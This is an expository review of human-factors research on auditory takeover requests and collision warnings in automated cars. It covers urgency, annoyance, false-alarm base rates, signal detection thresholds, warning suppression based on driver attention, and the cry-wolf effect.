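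### A tone loud enough to startle

The most urgent warnings make people jump. A sudden loud sound can trigger a movement that a person has already prepared, an effect researchers call StartReact. In *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task*, Griffith, Akkem and colleagues (2023) tested whether a 105-decibel tone lasting 40 milliseconds could speed up a takeover through this effect.

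The 28 participants, half adults and half teenagers, sat in a mock driver's compartment mounted on a sled. They rested their hands in their lap or typed a message on a phone. The sled then jerked sideways, as a car would in an emergency swerve. They had to turn the steering wheel as fast as they could until a marker on it lined up with another on a post. In half of these runs, the tone played 250 milliseconds before the sled moved.

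The participants lifted their hands 169 milliseconds after the sled started moving when they had heard the tone, and after 194 milliseconds when they had not. Adults touched the wheel after 435 milliseconds with the tone and 470 without it. The teenagers showed no similar gain. At 120 km/h, a car travels a little over a metre in the 35 milliseconds the adults gained.

Even this small gain may not be due to startle. Griffith and colleagues compared the tone with no warning, and the tone also gave participants a quarter of a second's notice that the sled was about to move. An ordinary beep might have helped them just as much.

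The advantage may also shrink with repetition. Griffith and colleagues cite earlier research in which a startling sound made people flex their ankle an average of 96 milliseconds sooner on the first attempt, but only 33 milliseconds sooner on later ones.

The sled experiment reveals little about whether drivers would tolerate such a tone every day. The researchers measured how participants moved, not how annoying they found the sound. Each participant heard the tone in four of eight sled runs and in a check in which the sled stayed still. They had volunteered, knew that something was about to happen and had already learned which movement to make. A driver watching a film would not be prepared in this way, and might hear the tone on hundreds of journeys, sometimes unnecessarily.

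Griffith and colleagues suggest that a tone this late might at least cause fewer nuisance alarms. Ordinary collision warnings can go off when young men brake as late as they normally do, and these drivers may then switch the system off. A tone 250 milliseconds before a swerve would avoid some of this, because by then the danger is almost certain. But a quarter of a second is far too short for a driver to look up and understand the traffic, so the tone could at most supplement an earlier takeover request.

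### Braking and steering afterwards

An urgent warning can make drivers brake harder without making them brake sooner. Fagerlönn (2010), in *Distracting Effects of Auditory Warnings on Experienced Drivers*, gave truck drivers in a simulator either a more or a less urgent warning and observed how they responded when a bus pulled out in front of them. Those who heard the more urgent warning found it more annoying and startling, and they braked significantly harder. They also tended to brake later, although the differences in response time and time to collision were not significant.

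Hard braking brought no measurable safety benefit in this experiment, and in real traffic it would increase the risk of being hit from behind, although it is sometimes the right response to a bus in the road. The drivers may have braked harder because they started later, or because the sound had made them tense. Earlier research had found that urgent alerts can worsen listeners' emotional state, which prompted Fagerlönn's experiment.

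By contrast, Wiese and Lee's drivers braked slightly more gently after the urgent warning. One difference is that their drivers met the same event repeatedly and knew to slow down behind the car in front, while the bus was a surprise. An urgent sound may do less harm when the driver already knows what to do. If so, urgent sounds are poorly suited to takeover requests caused by something the driver has never seen before. This is only a guess from two small experiments, one of which used professional drivers.

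There is less evidence on steering. In the takeover experiment by Politis, participants strayed further from the centre of the lane after the most urgent requests than after the milder ones. But this comparison is misleading, because the automation stayed on when a participant missed a mild request, giving a deviation of zero, whereas nobody was steering after a missed urgent request. Participants missed the urgent request in 15 of the 42 trials in which it was purely visual.

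Politis also tested warnings in manual driving. Participants kept their lane less well after a highly urgent warning than before it, while milder warnings, which they had to ignore, did not disturb their steering. After the urgent warnings, participants were also braking for a car ahead, which could explain some of the worse lane keeping. Startle is another possible cause. Politis cites a study by Biondi and co-workers in which beeping warnings startled drivers and made their driving worse.

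However, loud sounds do not always harm steering. Griffith's group previously found that their startling tone made adults steer more accurately in the sled task. As with the gain in speed, these adults had practised a single movement and had no other traffic to avoid. Neither the sled nor the braking experiments measured how accurately people steer when they have to choose between braking and changing lanes after a loud warning, which would be much more useful to know.

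### Annoyance and workload

In Wiese and Lee's first experiment, drivers rated the louder, denser warning about as urgent as the milder one, with averages of 4.93 and 4.98 out of 10. But they rated the louder warning as more annoying, at 5.30 compared with 4.35, and as less appropriate.

The two sound densities in the second experiment differed even more, with average urgency ratings of 38 and 61 in earlier laboratory tests. In the simulator, the difference in urgency was no longer statistically significant. Drivers still rated the denser warning as more annoying, though that difference fell just short of significance, and they again found it less appropriate.

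The timing of the ratings may explain this. People in a laboratory typically hear many sounds in quick succession and can compare them. Wiese and Lee's drivers heard only one version of the collision warning in each drive, and rated it afterwards. They may have judged its urgency by what it was for, since a collision warning is urgent however it sounds. A car owner similarly has nothing to compare the warnings with, because the car has only one set. The extra urgency that a designer measures in the laboratory may therefore be hard to notice in the car, while the extra annoyance remains.

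Politis obtained more encouraging ratings for takeover requests. The 21 people who later played the memory game first rated each request while sitting in the simulated self-driving car. They clearly distinguished three levels of urgency, and found the most urgent requests more annoying than the others but also more effective. Average annoyance stayed between "slightly" and "moderately" on a five-point scale. Vibration alone, however, was rated both the most annoying type of request and the least effective.

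These participants rated each request right after hearing it, as people do in a laboratory. The requests used words such as "danger" and "notice", spoken in different tones of voice, which made the level of urgency obvious. The participants heard each request only a few times, so their ratings don't show how they would feel about the word "danger" after a month of commuting.

Annoyance may also make driving harder. Wiese and Lee measured drivers' workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. In the first experiment, drivers reported a workload of 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 7 with the louder warning and 1.78 with the milder one. Drivers who found the collision warning and e-mail alert more annoying also tended to report a higher workload, with a correlation of .23 in the first experiment and .52 in the second.

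A correlation alone could mean that drivers who were struggling found everything more annoying. The first experiment supports the view that the sound itself added to the workload, because the same drivers tried both versions. The second experiment did not repeat this result, as neither the density nor the length of the warning significantly affected workload.

Wiese and Lee also tested urgency mapping. If it reduces confusion, drivers should report less workload when the collision warning sounds much more urgent to them than the e-mail alert. There was essentially no such relationship in the first experiment and only a weak one in the second (r = −.22). Making both sounds less annoying looked like a more promising way to reduce workload than making them differ more in urgency.

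Designers should therefore test whether a more urgent sound improves the response, rather than assume from the ratings that it does. Urgency mapping can still be useful, because drivers may need the sound to judge how much time they have.

### When there is time to spare

Drivers do not need to react quickly when the car can plan a takeover, such as one before a motorway exit. In *Beyond Beeps*, Kim, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2025) designed quieter signals for these situations using sounds that drivers already hear. They turned down the driver's music, amplified the road noise, or did both. In a driving simulator, these changes improved drivers' reaction time and awareness of the situation without annoying them. Doing both worked particularly well.

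One likely reason is that these sounds help the driver with the next task. Fading the music removes a distraction, and road noise is a natural reminder of the road, while a beep only signals that the driver has to do something. But the method depends partly on music being on, and a driver wearing headphones or absorbed in a conversation could miss the change. Since the takeovers were scheduled, the results do not show that a subtle sound would be enough in an emergency. UNECE's Regulation 157 would also still require a vibration, so designers could use this kind of soundscape to lead into the formal request but not to replace it.

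Another approach is to split the request into an early warning and a later alarm. Brandenburg and Epple showed 53 people online video clips of takeover requests and asked them to imagine that they were reading text messages in a self-driving car. Some requests had a single alarm, while others first announced that roadworks were ahead and the driver would have to take over soon. Participants rated the two-step requests more useful (65 out of 100, compared with 56) and more attractive. Their favourite request combined two steps with speech and text.

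Brandenburg and Epple cite a simulator study by Walch and co-workers in which drivers also preferred two steps but took longer to take over. This is not necessarily a disadvantage, because if the early warning comes well ahead of the roadworks, drivers can use the extra time to put down the phone and look at the traffic. Measuring only takeover time would make this preparation look like a delay.

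Wiese and Lee found a similar benefit from an early sound, although they had not been looking for it. In their second experiment, drivers released the accelerator 270 milliseconds sooner when an e-mail alert sounded one second before the collision warning. They think the drivers were preparing for the distraction of dealing with the e-mail. The early alert saved nearly as much time as making the collision warning both louder and denser in the first experiment. But in that first experiment, an e-mail alert only 300 milliseconds before the warning delayed the response by 240 milliseconds. Two sounds too close together can interfere with each other, so a two-step request needs a clear gap between its steps.

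The table converts the main results into distance at 120 km/h. The responses differ, so the rows show the rough size of each effect but do not rank the designs.

| Change to the warning | Response measured | Time saved (seconds) | Distance at 120 km/h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound added to a visual takeover request | Pressing the brake | 1.24 | 41 m | Politis, Brewster and Pollick |
| Louder, denser collision warning | Releasing the accelerator | 0.325 | 11 m | Wiese and Lee |
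| Louder, denser collision warning | Foot reaching the brake | About 0.13 | 4 m | Wiese and Lee |
| E-mail alert one second before the collision warning | Releasing the accelerator | 0.27 | 9 m | Wiese and Lee |
| Medium-urgency takeover request instead of a low-urgency one | Pressing a button | 0.04 | 1 m | Politis |
| Startling tone instead of no warning, adults only | Touching the wheel | 0.035 | 1 m | Griffith and colleagues |

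A more intense sound is most useful when the driver might otherwise miss the request, for example over a loud film. Once the driver has noticed it, further urgency saves perhaps a tenth of a second, and sometimes nothing. A car at motorway speed travels about four metres in that time, which could prevent a collision if the car in front has just braked and the driver only has to press the pedal. With a time budget of seven seconds, a tenth of a second is less than 2% of the total. The driver needs most of the remaining time to understand the situation and steady the car, and a harsher sound does not help with either and may make both more difficult.

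For car warnings in general, Wiese and Lee similarly recommend giving urgency the most weight when a warning is highly critical and has few false alarms, and paying more attention to annoyance in the rest. For a planned takeover, this favours a request that starts gently and becomes harsh only if the driver does not respond. Most drivers would then rarely hear the harsh sound, but it would still sound for those who missed the gentle one.

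## Why most warnings of rare dangers are false, and what filtering can do

Designers can change the sound of a takeover request, but they have much less control over how often the request is needed. When a danger is rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly needless warnings. Engineers can filter out some of these, but they risk removing a real warning too.

### Overlapping evidence

According to *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000), engineers developed signal detection theory for radio receivers in the 1950s, and psychologists soon applied it to people. The theory also suits a car that has to detect when its driver needs to take over.

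Suppose the car's software combines its camera, radar and map data into one number, the strength of the evidence that the driver will have to take over. Vanishing lane markings push the number up, but so might a wet road in low sun. If engineers recorded the number on thousands of occasions and plotted those when the car could carry on separately from those when it needed the driver, they would get two bell-shaped curves. The second curve would peak at a higher value, but the two would overlap because some harmless situations produce higher numbers than some dangerous ones.

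The car also needs a threshold, the level of evidence above which it sounds the request. The hit rate is the share of real hazards above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations above it. While the curves for hazards and harmless situations overlap, no threshold avoids both misses and false alarms. Lowering it catches more hazards but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

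A better detector moves the two curves apart. Researchers measure the distance between the peaks in standard deviations and call it sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A detector that catches 99% of hazards and sounds in 1% of harmless situations has a d′ of 2.33 − (−2.33), or about 4.65, which is very good. Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ the same.

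Signal detection theory assumes that every situation either is or isn't a hazard, but outside the laboratory this is often untrue. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock give the example of air traffic control, where two aircraft are legally in conflict if they come within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may treat a gap of eight miles as urgent when many planes are climbing and descending, and ignore a gap of six in level cruise. In their "fuzzy" version of the theory, a situation can be a hazard to some degree between 0 and 1, so one warning can be partly a hit and partly a false alarm. Faded lane markings are probably a hazard of this kind, so any count of false takeover requests depends on how serious a situation must be for the person counting to call it a hazard.

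### Placing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common hazards are and how much each error costs. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be with a hazard than without one. The request should sound when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

Here p is the base rate, or how often the hazard occurs. C(false alarm) is how much worse a needless request is than silence. C(miss) is how much worse silence about a real hazard is than a request.

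A false takeover request interrupts the driver, who may then steer badly in a hurry on a road the car could have handled. It may also worsen the driver's response to the next request. Missing a real danger mainly risks a crash with nobody ready to drive. A miss does less harm if the car can stop safely by itself, or if a request would have come too late for the driver to help.

The threshold for issuing a takeover request rises when hazards are rare and falls when misses are serious. Suppose that a hazard occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Multiplying the odds against a hazard (999) by the relative harm of a false alarm (1/1,000) gives a threshold of almost exactly 1, so the request should sound whenever the evidence fits a hazard at least as well as it fits a harmless situation. Because hazards are so rare, evidence right at this threshold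 means only about a 0.1% chance of a real one, but a miss is so harmful that a designer would be right to issue the request even though it is almost certainly needless.

Jones also sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a missed danger against the harm of an unnecessary alert, which includes the driver's lost trust. That loss is hard to measure, since it probably depends on how many needless alerts the driver has already had. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites Sorkin and Woods's finding that a person with an automated detector may outperform a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. This suggests choosing the threshold that works best for the car and driver together, which may be stricter than the best threshold for the detector alone.

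### The base-rate arithmetic

Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by a real hazard. It follows from Bayes' theorem, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give as

p(H | D) = p(D | H) × p(H) / p(D)

where H is a hypothesis and D is data. In this case H is "there is a hazard" and D is "the request sounded".

An episode is any occasion when the software has to assess whether the car can carry on, such as when a lorry merges or there is a shadow under a bridge. Suppose 1 in 1,000 episodes involves a hazard, so that 100,000 episodes include 100 hazards and 99,900 harmless episodes. A detector that catches 99% of hazards and gives false alarms in 1% of harmless episodes will catch 99 hazards and give 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 takeover requests, or about 1 in 11, are then for real hazards.

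If hazards are ten times as common, at 1 in 100, the same detector gives 990 hits and 990 false alarms, so half the requests are real. A driver would probably trust the detector far more, even though it is no better than before.

The table shows the effect of moving this detector's threshold, with the base rate back at 1 in 1,000 and two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Hazards caught (of 100) | Hazards missed | False alarms | Real requests |
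|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9 | 0.1 | About 5,900 | 1 in 60 |
| Middle | 99 | 1 | 999 | 1 in 11 |
| High | 94 | 6 | 93 | 1 in 2 |

The high threshold removes more than nine-tenths of the false alarms, but it misses six times as many hazards as the middle one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm roughly triples. The high threshold would be the best choice only if a miss were about 26 times as bad as a false alarm, and few designers would accept that ratio for a driver who is sleeping or watching a film at motorway speed.

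Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They acknowledged that engineers had developed cheap, reliable radars and sensitive alarm systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates. But they showed analytically that, because collisions are so rare, the probability of a collision given an alarm can still be quite low.

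How often a false-alarm rate of 1% would disturb a driver depends on the number of episodes. If the car met 20 episodes an hour, the driver would get a false request about every 5 hours and a real one about every 50. At 200 episodes an hour, false requests would come twice an hour.

### How rare collisions are on the road

Real base rates for collisions are much lower than 1 in 1,000. *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)* (Smith and Zhang, 2004) cites two estimates for rear-end collisions. Horowitz and Dingus estimated that an individual has one every 25 years. Knipling and co-workers estimated that a vehicle has a 9% chance of striking another in a police-reported rear-end collision during its working life, which averages 11.5 years. That is one such collision per vehicle every 128 years. The second estimate is lower partly because it counts only the striking vehicle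 and only reported collisions.

Smith and Zhang compare these figures with early results from ACAS, a US field test of forward collision warnings, in which the first 15 drivers got about 1.5 alerts an hour. At that rate, someone who drove for an hour a day would hear nearly 14,000 alerts and have one collision in 25 years. The J2400 guidelines for these systems recommend less than one nuisance alert a week, but even one a week would add up to 1,300 in 25 years.

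These ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a warning before a near miss is also useful and near misses are more common than collisions. Smith and Zhang accept this, but argue that if a system gives more than one nuisance alert an hour, these would still outnumber the appropriate alerts by several orders of magnitude.

The share of false alarms may be smaller for takeover requests than for collision warnings, because a Level 3 car reaches the limits of its automation far more often than it has a collision. The base rate therefore depends partly on how capable the automation is. If engineers improve the car's driving so that it rarely needs help, without changing the detector, a larger share of the requests will be false.

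### Earlier warnings rest on weaker evidence

Jones describes a basic conflict between giving drivers time to respond and alerting them unnecessarily. In his example, a car travelling at 60 mph (97 km/h) approaches a stopped object and can brake at 0.8 g. The distance it needs is

distance = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs the alert about 87 metres before the object, and one who takes 3 seconds needs it about 128 metres before. By the same formula, a six-second response requires about 207 metres. Steering around the object takes only about 70 metres with a 1.5-second response, but it requires an empty lane.

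The evidence is weaker at these longer distances because sensors measure distant objects less accurately and may place a parked car in the wrong lane. The traffic also has more time to change, so even with perfect measurements the software would have to predict what other drivers will do. Jones describes a car on a bend that points straight at a roadside object for a fraction of a second. A simple algorithm would predict a collision, although the driver is about to steer past the object.

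In signal detection terms, the two curves move closer together as the warning gets earlier. If d′ fell from 4.65 to 3 at the longer range, a threshold that still caught 99% of hazards would also trigger a warning in about 25% of harmless episodes. With a hazard in 1 of 1,000 episodes, about 1 warning in 250 would be for a real hazard.

Jones plots this conflict as a "system operating characteristic" curve. For each possible moment of alerting, the curve shows the probability that the alert leads to a safe outcome against the probability that it was unnecessary. A very early alert gives the driver ample time to act but is usually unnecessary, while a very late one is almost always necessary but leaves no time. The curve reflects the sensors, the prediction and the driver's response together, so it can get worse if drivers start to doubt the alerts, even if the equipment stays the same.

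Takeover requests have to come early enough for a driver who has been looking elsewhere to respond. With a time budget of seven seconds, a slow car ahead could pull onto the hard shoulder and stop being a hazard before the driver has taken over. A car that slows down as soon as it detects a possible hazard might gain time to collect better evidence before alerting the driver, though slowing suddenly on a motorway endangers the traffic behind.

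### Planned requests

This arithmetic hardly affects planned requests. A car that has to hand over at a motorway exit can locate the exit from its map and the driver's route. Nearly every request is therefore necessary, and the car can give it minutes ahead without losing accuracy. The main exceptions occur when the map is outdated or the driver has changed plans.

Averaging the two kinds of request can therefore be misleading. Suppose a driver gets 10 planned requests in one month, all real, and 11 triggered by the sensors, of which 1 is real. Overall, 11 of the 21 requests are real, which seems tolerable, but 10 of the 11 sensor-triggered requests are false. If both kinds sound the same, false emergencies could weaken the driver's response to planned handovers. Giving each kind its own sound would help protect that response, but would also make it easier for the driver to learn that the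 emergency sound is usually wrong.

### Better sensing

The most direct remedy is a better detector. In the earlier illustration, where 1 in 1,000 episodes contains a hazard, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half the requests to be real, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be real, without the detector missing more hazards.

The ACAS pilots show that engineers can greatly reduce nuisance alerts but can easily lose that gain. Smith and Zhang report that 12 drivers in an early pilot got 92 alerts, or 6.6 per 100 miles, most of them probably nuisances. Stationary objects caused 42 of the 92. The engineers then modified the system, which cut the nuisance rate on the same route by 59%. But in the next pilot, the alert rate rose to about 9.8 per 100 miles, partly because the algorithm issued alerts too readily in cold weather.

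The final design did much better, giving 0.9 alerts per 100 miles over 101,000 miles (LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues, 2008, *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype*). About a third of these alerts were for objects that the sensors had never detected moving.

One simple way to remove those alerts is to ignore any object the sensors have never detected moving. LeBlanc and colleagues evaluated a test car whose developers chose this approach because they worried that false alerts would spoil drivers' opinion of the whole system. But this filter would also ignore a lorry that broke down before the car arrived. Missing the lorry may be acceptable when a person is driving, but not when the car is driving itself.

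Newer systems use better cameras, laser sensors and neural networks. The review *Comprehensive Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Driver Monitoring and Analyzing Safety* describes one system that combined camera and laser data to locate objects more accurately, and a camera-based collision warning system that detected vehicles with a precision above 0.85. This means that more than 85% of the objects it identified as vehicles were vehicles. The share of collision warnings that are real can be far lower, because almost all correctly identified vehicles pose no threat.

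### Suppressing warnings when the driver is attending

A warning is also unnecessary if the driver has already seen the hazard. The SAVE-IT project, which the parts maker Delphi carried out for the US Department of Transportation, used this idea to adapt collision and lane-departure warnings to the driver.

A camera on the steering column of a Buick measured which way the driver's head was turned. The car withheld a lane-departure warning if the driver's head had faced forward at any time in the previous two seconds. For forward collision warnings, the software worked out the warning distance from an assumed response time, normally 2.6 seconds. The adaptive version assumed 0.6 seconds for a driver facing forward and up to 3.6 seconds for one who had looked away for more than two seconds, so inattentive drivers got earlier warnings. Warnings for attentive drivers were delayed, and often the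 driver braked or the car in front turned off during the delay, so no warning sounded.

LeBlanc and colleagues had 12 drivers follow a route of about 85 miles around Ann Arbor and Detroit, once with ordinary warnings and once with adaptive ones. One driver completed only the ordinary drive. With adaptive warnings, lane-departure warnings fell from 9.0 to 1.0 per 100 miles, and forward collision warnings fell from 6.0 to 2.4. The researchers reviewed video of 53 forward warnings that the system had suppressed and judged the driver attentive every time.

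None of the ten lane-departure warnings that still sounded went to a driver who had stopped watching the road. In eight cases, the system had misjudged the direction of the driver's head. In the other two, the driver's head was turned but their eyes were on the road ahead. So suppression removed almost nine-tenths of the lane warnings, but the rest were all needless. Base rates explain this too, because cars so rarely drift out of their lane while the driver looks away for two seconds that it didn't happen once in the test, whereas the head tracker made errors regularly.

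The researchers also applied the rules to recordings from earlier field tests. In 236 lane-departure alerts, none of which appeared dangerous, no driver had looked away for the full two seconds, so a perfect head tracker would have suppressed all of them. LeBlanc and colleagues estimated that the adaptive rules would have cut the 169 forward collision alerts by about 72%.

In 25 of the 169 cases in this second analysis, the driver had looked away for part of the time before the alert, and 18 of those alerts were false alarms caused by objects outside the car's path. Drivers may look away more readily when there is nothing in front of them. If so, a system that warns only inattentive drivers would give fewer alerts, but a larger share of them could be false.

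The evidence that the earlier warnings helped inattentive drivers was weak. On a test track, 26 drivers typed an address into a navigation system while the vehicle in front braked unexpectedly. In the 27 trials where the warning surprised the driver, drivers with the adaptive system braked significantly sooner after the lead vehicle began to slow than drivers with the other system. But the seven drivers who were surprised under both systems showed no significant difference between the two.

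### When the driver monitor is wrong

Suppression makes the warning depend on a second detector, which monitors the driver. If this monitor mistakes an attentive driver for an inattentive one, the driver gets a needless warning. The opposite mistake withholds or delays a warning that the driver needs. LeBlanc and colleagues considered this second error the greater safety concern, and probably unavoidable with the technology of the time.

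Suppose the hazard detector catches 99% of hazards, but the monitor mistakes 5% of inattentive drivers for attentive ones and silences their warnings. Inattentive drivers would then get a warning for only 0.99 × 0.95, or 94%, of hazards. The 6% missed is the same as with the high threshold in the earlier table, even though the detector still catches 99% of hazards.

The errors may also affect the drivers in most danger. A driver who is falling asleep can face straight ahead while the car drifts out of its lane, and SAVE-IT's rule would suppress the warning. The evaluation therefore recommended a separate system to detect drowsiness. Head direction also cannot show what a driver has understood. A driver may be fully engaged in driving but looking in the mirror when the car in front brakes.

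Takeover requests are harder to suppress. A Level 3 driver who is watching the road still isn't driving, so the car has to request a takeover anyway. The monitor could instead change how the request begins, with a quiet chime for a driver watching the road and a stronger signal for one watching a film. Delaying the request for attentive drivers would let the car collect more evidence, but UNECE's Regulation 157 requires a request as soon as the car detects an unplanned event.

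Adapting the timing would also give drivers who look away more needless requests than other drivers, because they need the earliest requests, which rest on the weakest evidence. They would be the least likely to have seen the reason for a request.

### Alarms that show how sure the system is

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable a hazard is, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. In principle, people can respond quickly to a high-level alarm and check a low-level one when they have time.

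In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms from a simulated monitoring system that indicated how likely a signal was. People performed a tracking task while monitoring four numbers on a display for the signal. The alarms could improve performance on both tasks, and the likelihood information helped people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load.

Later results are mixed. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, cites research suggesting that three-level alarms could reduce the problems of on-off alarms and make decisions more accurate. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one in an experiment with a cockpit traffic display.

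The earlier illustration suggests why the benefit might be limited. A designer could use the high threshold for a strong alarm and the middle threshold for a weak one. In 100,000 episodes, the strong alarm would sound for 94 real hazards and give 93 false alarms, so drivers would have good reason to obey it. The weak alarm would sound for only 5 real hazards and give more than 900 false alarms, so only about 1 in 180 of its warnings would be real. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it, and those 5 hazards would in effect become misses. Using two alarms sorts the warnings by quality but doesn't reduce the total number of false alarms.

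Evidence usually improves as a hazard gets closer, so a weak alarm can become a strong one while there is still time to act. Jones tested a version of this in a driving simulator, with a mild early alert and a more serious late one. Drivers met eight staged hazards, two with each of four systems: no alerts, late alerts only, and two versions that added an early alert. Drivers who got early alerts avoided hazards more effectively and responded earlier and more consistently. The early alert worked even when it left the driver to decide whether to act. But the drivers met eight hazards in a short session, far more than they would on the road, so the results do not show how people would treat the early alert after months of needless ones.

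Jones also proposed showing drivers where the hazard was, for example with a marker on the windscreen. Drivers could then check the alert faster, and might tolerate a needless one better because they could see what had caused it. A takeover request could similarly include the reason for it, such as unclear lane markings, though this would not help with a phantom obstacle.

The value of a weak alarm depends on how easily the driver can check it. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found that likelihood alarm systems had no advantage over on-off alarms when checking an alarm was harder. This makes weak alarms less promising for a driver watching a film in a Level 3 car, because checking the traffic is already a large part of taking over.

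## How false alarms weaken the response to later warnings

Repeated false alarms can lower people's trust in an alarm system, and they then respond to it later or less often, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Most warnings of rare dangers are false alarms, so a driver may well hear several before the first real one. The effect appears fairly easily in laboratory experiments but less consistently in driving experiments, where it seems to depend on what the driver can see, how many false alarms there have been and perhaps which alarm came first.

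### Waiting for an electric shock

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a series of experiments on how people respond to a new threat after an earlier one was not carried out. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock and gave them warnings. In one version, three warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock over three minutes. People could protect themselves at any point before the shock.

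Breznitz measured how likely people were to take protective action, how much action they took and how long they delayed it. A false alarm might worsen one of these without affecting the others. For example, a driver might still take over after every request but start two seconds later, or might look up without putting down the phone. An experiment that records only whether drivers respond would miss both changes.

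Most of the people who protected themselves did so as soon as Warning A began, even though they had three minutes. Breznitz thought this timing might explain how people's fear was related to what they did about it, so in his next experiment he used instructions to change how long they had to decide.

Takeover requests often escalate in stages too. If drivers behave like Breznitz's volunteers, most of those who respond will do so at the first, gentle stage, and a driver who lets it pass may already have decided to ignore the request. But a takeover lasts seconds rather than minutes, and a driver in a Level 3 car is often doing something else instead of waiting for the next warning.

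### Responding as often as alarms are true

People doing another task have to decide which alarms are worth interrupting it for. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) sounded alarms while 138 students worked on a demanding coordination task. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%.

About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. For example, when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of all the alarms. The other students responded to every alarm or to none.

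Probability matching sounds sensible but works badly if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who answers 25 at random will answer about 6 of the true ones and miss the other 19. If p is the share of true alarms, the share of correct decisions is

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 62.5% when p is 0.25. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. Answering every alarm would be right only 25% of the time but would catch all the real problems, which matters more if a miss is very costly. So the minority who answered all or none were not necessarily being careless. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts and Their Impact*, report that such people explained their choice as the best way to keep their attention on the main task.

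If 1 takeover request in 11 was real, a driver who matched probabilities would answer 1 in 11 and probably ignore the real one. Few drivers are likely to go that far, because ignoring a request is a serious risk and they can usually look at the road before deciding. The students did not risk a crash by ignoring an alarm. But looking takes effort, and busy people may do it less. Weibull and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people responded less well to alarms when either the main task or the alarm task became more demanding.

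### Compliance and reliance

Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is responding when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that no response is needed when it is silent. This distinction leads to the prediction that false alarms will mainly lower compliance, because they make warnings less informative, and that misses will mainly lower reliance, because they make silence less reassuring.

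A perfectly logical driver would behave this way. With the detector from the earlier illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% cuts the share of requests that are real from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 100. But the chance that a silent episode contains a hazard barely changes, from about 1 in 99,000 to 1 in 90,000, so the driver would have no new reason to check the road between requests.

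*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that neither compliance nor reliance implies a particular psychological cause, so researchers can test the prediction without measuring trust. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had people perform a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. Misses appeared to lower only reliance, as predicted. But false alarms lowered both, and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

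One likely reason is that people form a single opinion of the whole system. A false alarm is hard to overlook because it interrupts what they are doing, but they may never notice a miss that does no harm. Someone who decides after several false alarms that the system is poor may also stop trusting that no warning means no problem.

For a driver, lower reliance means watching the road more. This does no harm at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to watch the road anyway, and can even improve safety. *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers* (2007) describes a simulator experiment with 43 people who drove while doing another task. They responded to a less reliable system's alarms by leaving a longer gap to the car ahead, but depended too much on the warnings of more reliable systems and followed more closely.

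Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, cite another simulator study in which a system that gave false alarms had an advantage over a perfect one. Drivers who had learned to ignore the oversensitive system were less affected when it missed a real danger, because they were watching for hazards themselves. But at Level 3, a driver who keeps checking the road because of false alarms has lost most of the benefit of being allowed to look away.

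### How reliable a warning system has to be

A warning system might be so unreliable that people would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled the results of earlier experiments with imperfect aids and estimated that people tended to perform worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%.

This figure is a rough average, and it is hard to apply to cars, partly because researchers define "reliability" in two ways. In Bliss's experiments, it is the share of alarms that are true. In others, it is the share of all situations the system classifies correctly, including those where it correctly gives no warning. The detector in the earlier illustration is 99% reliable by the second definition, but only 1 in 11 of its warnings is real, so it passes the 70% test by that definition and fails it by Bliss's.

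Driving research has also produced mixed results on imperfect warnings. Song and Wolfe timed how quickly people spotted a hazard in dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds, and found no benefit from warnings that were right 80% of the time. However, in their first experiment, with 46 drivers and a hazard in every clip, three beeps helped people locate the hazard sooner, even when the beeps began a tenth of a second after it did. The beeps helped despite being missing from a fifth of the clips.

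The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added clips without a hazard, so that some beeps were false alarms. The beeps were right in 80% of clips for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group spotted hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them.

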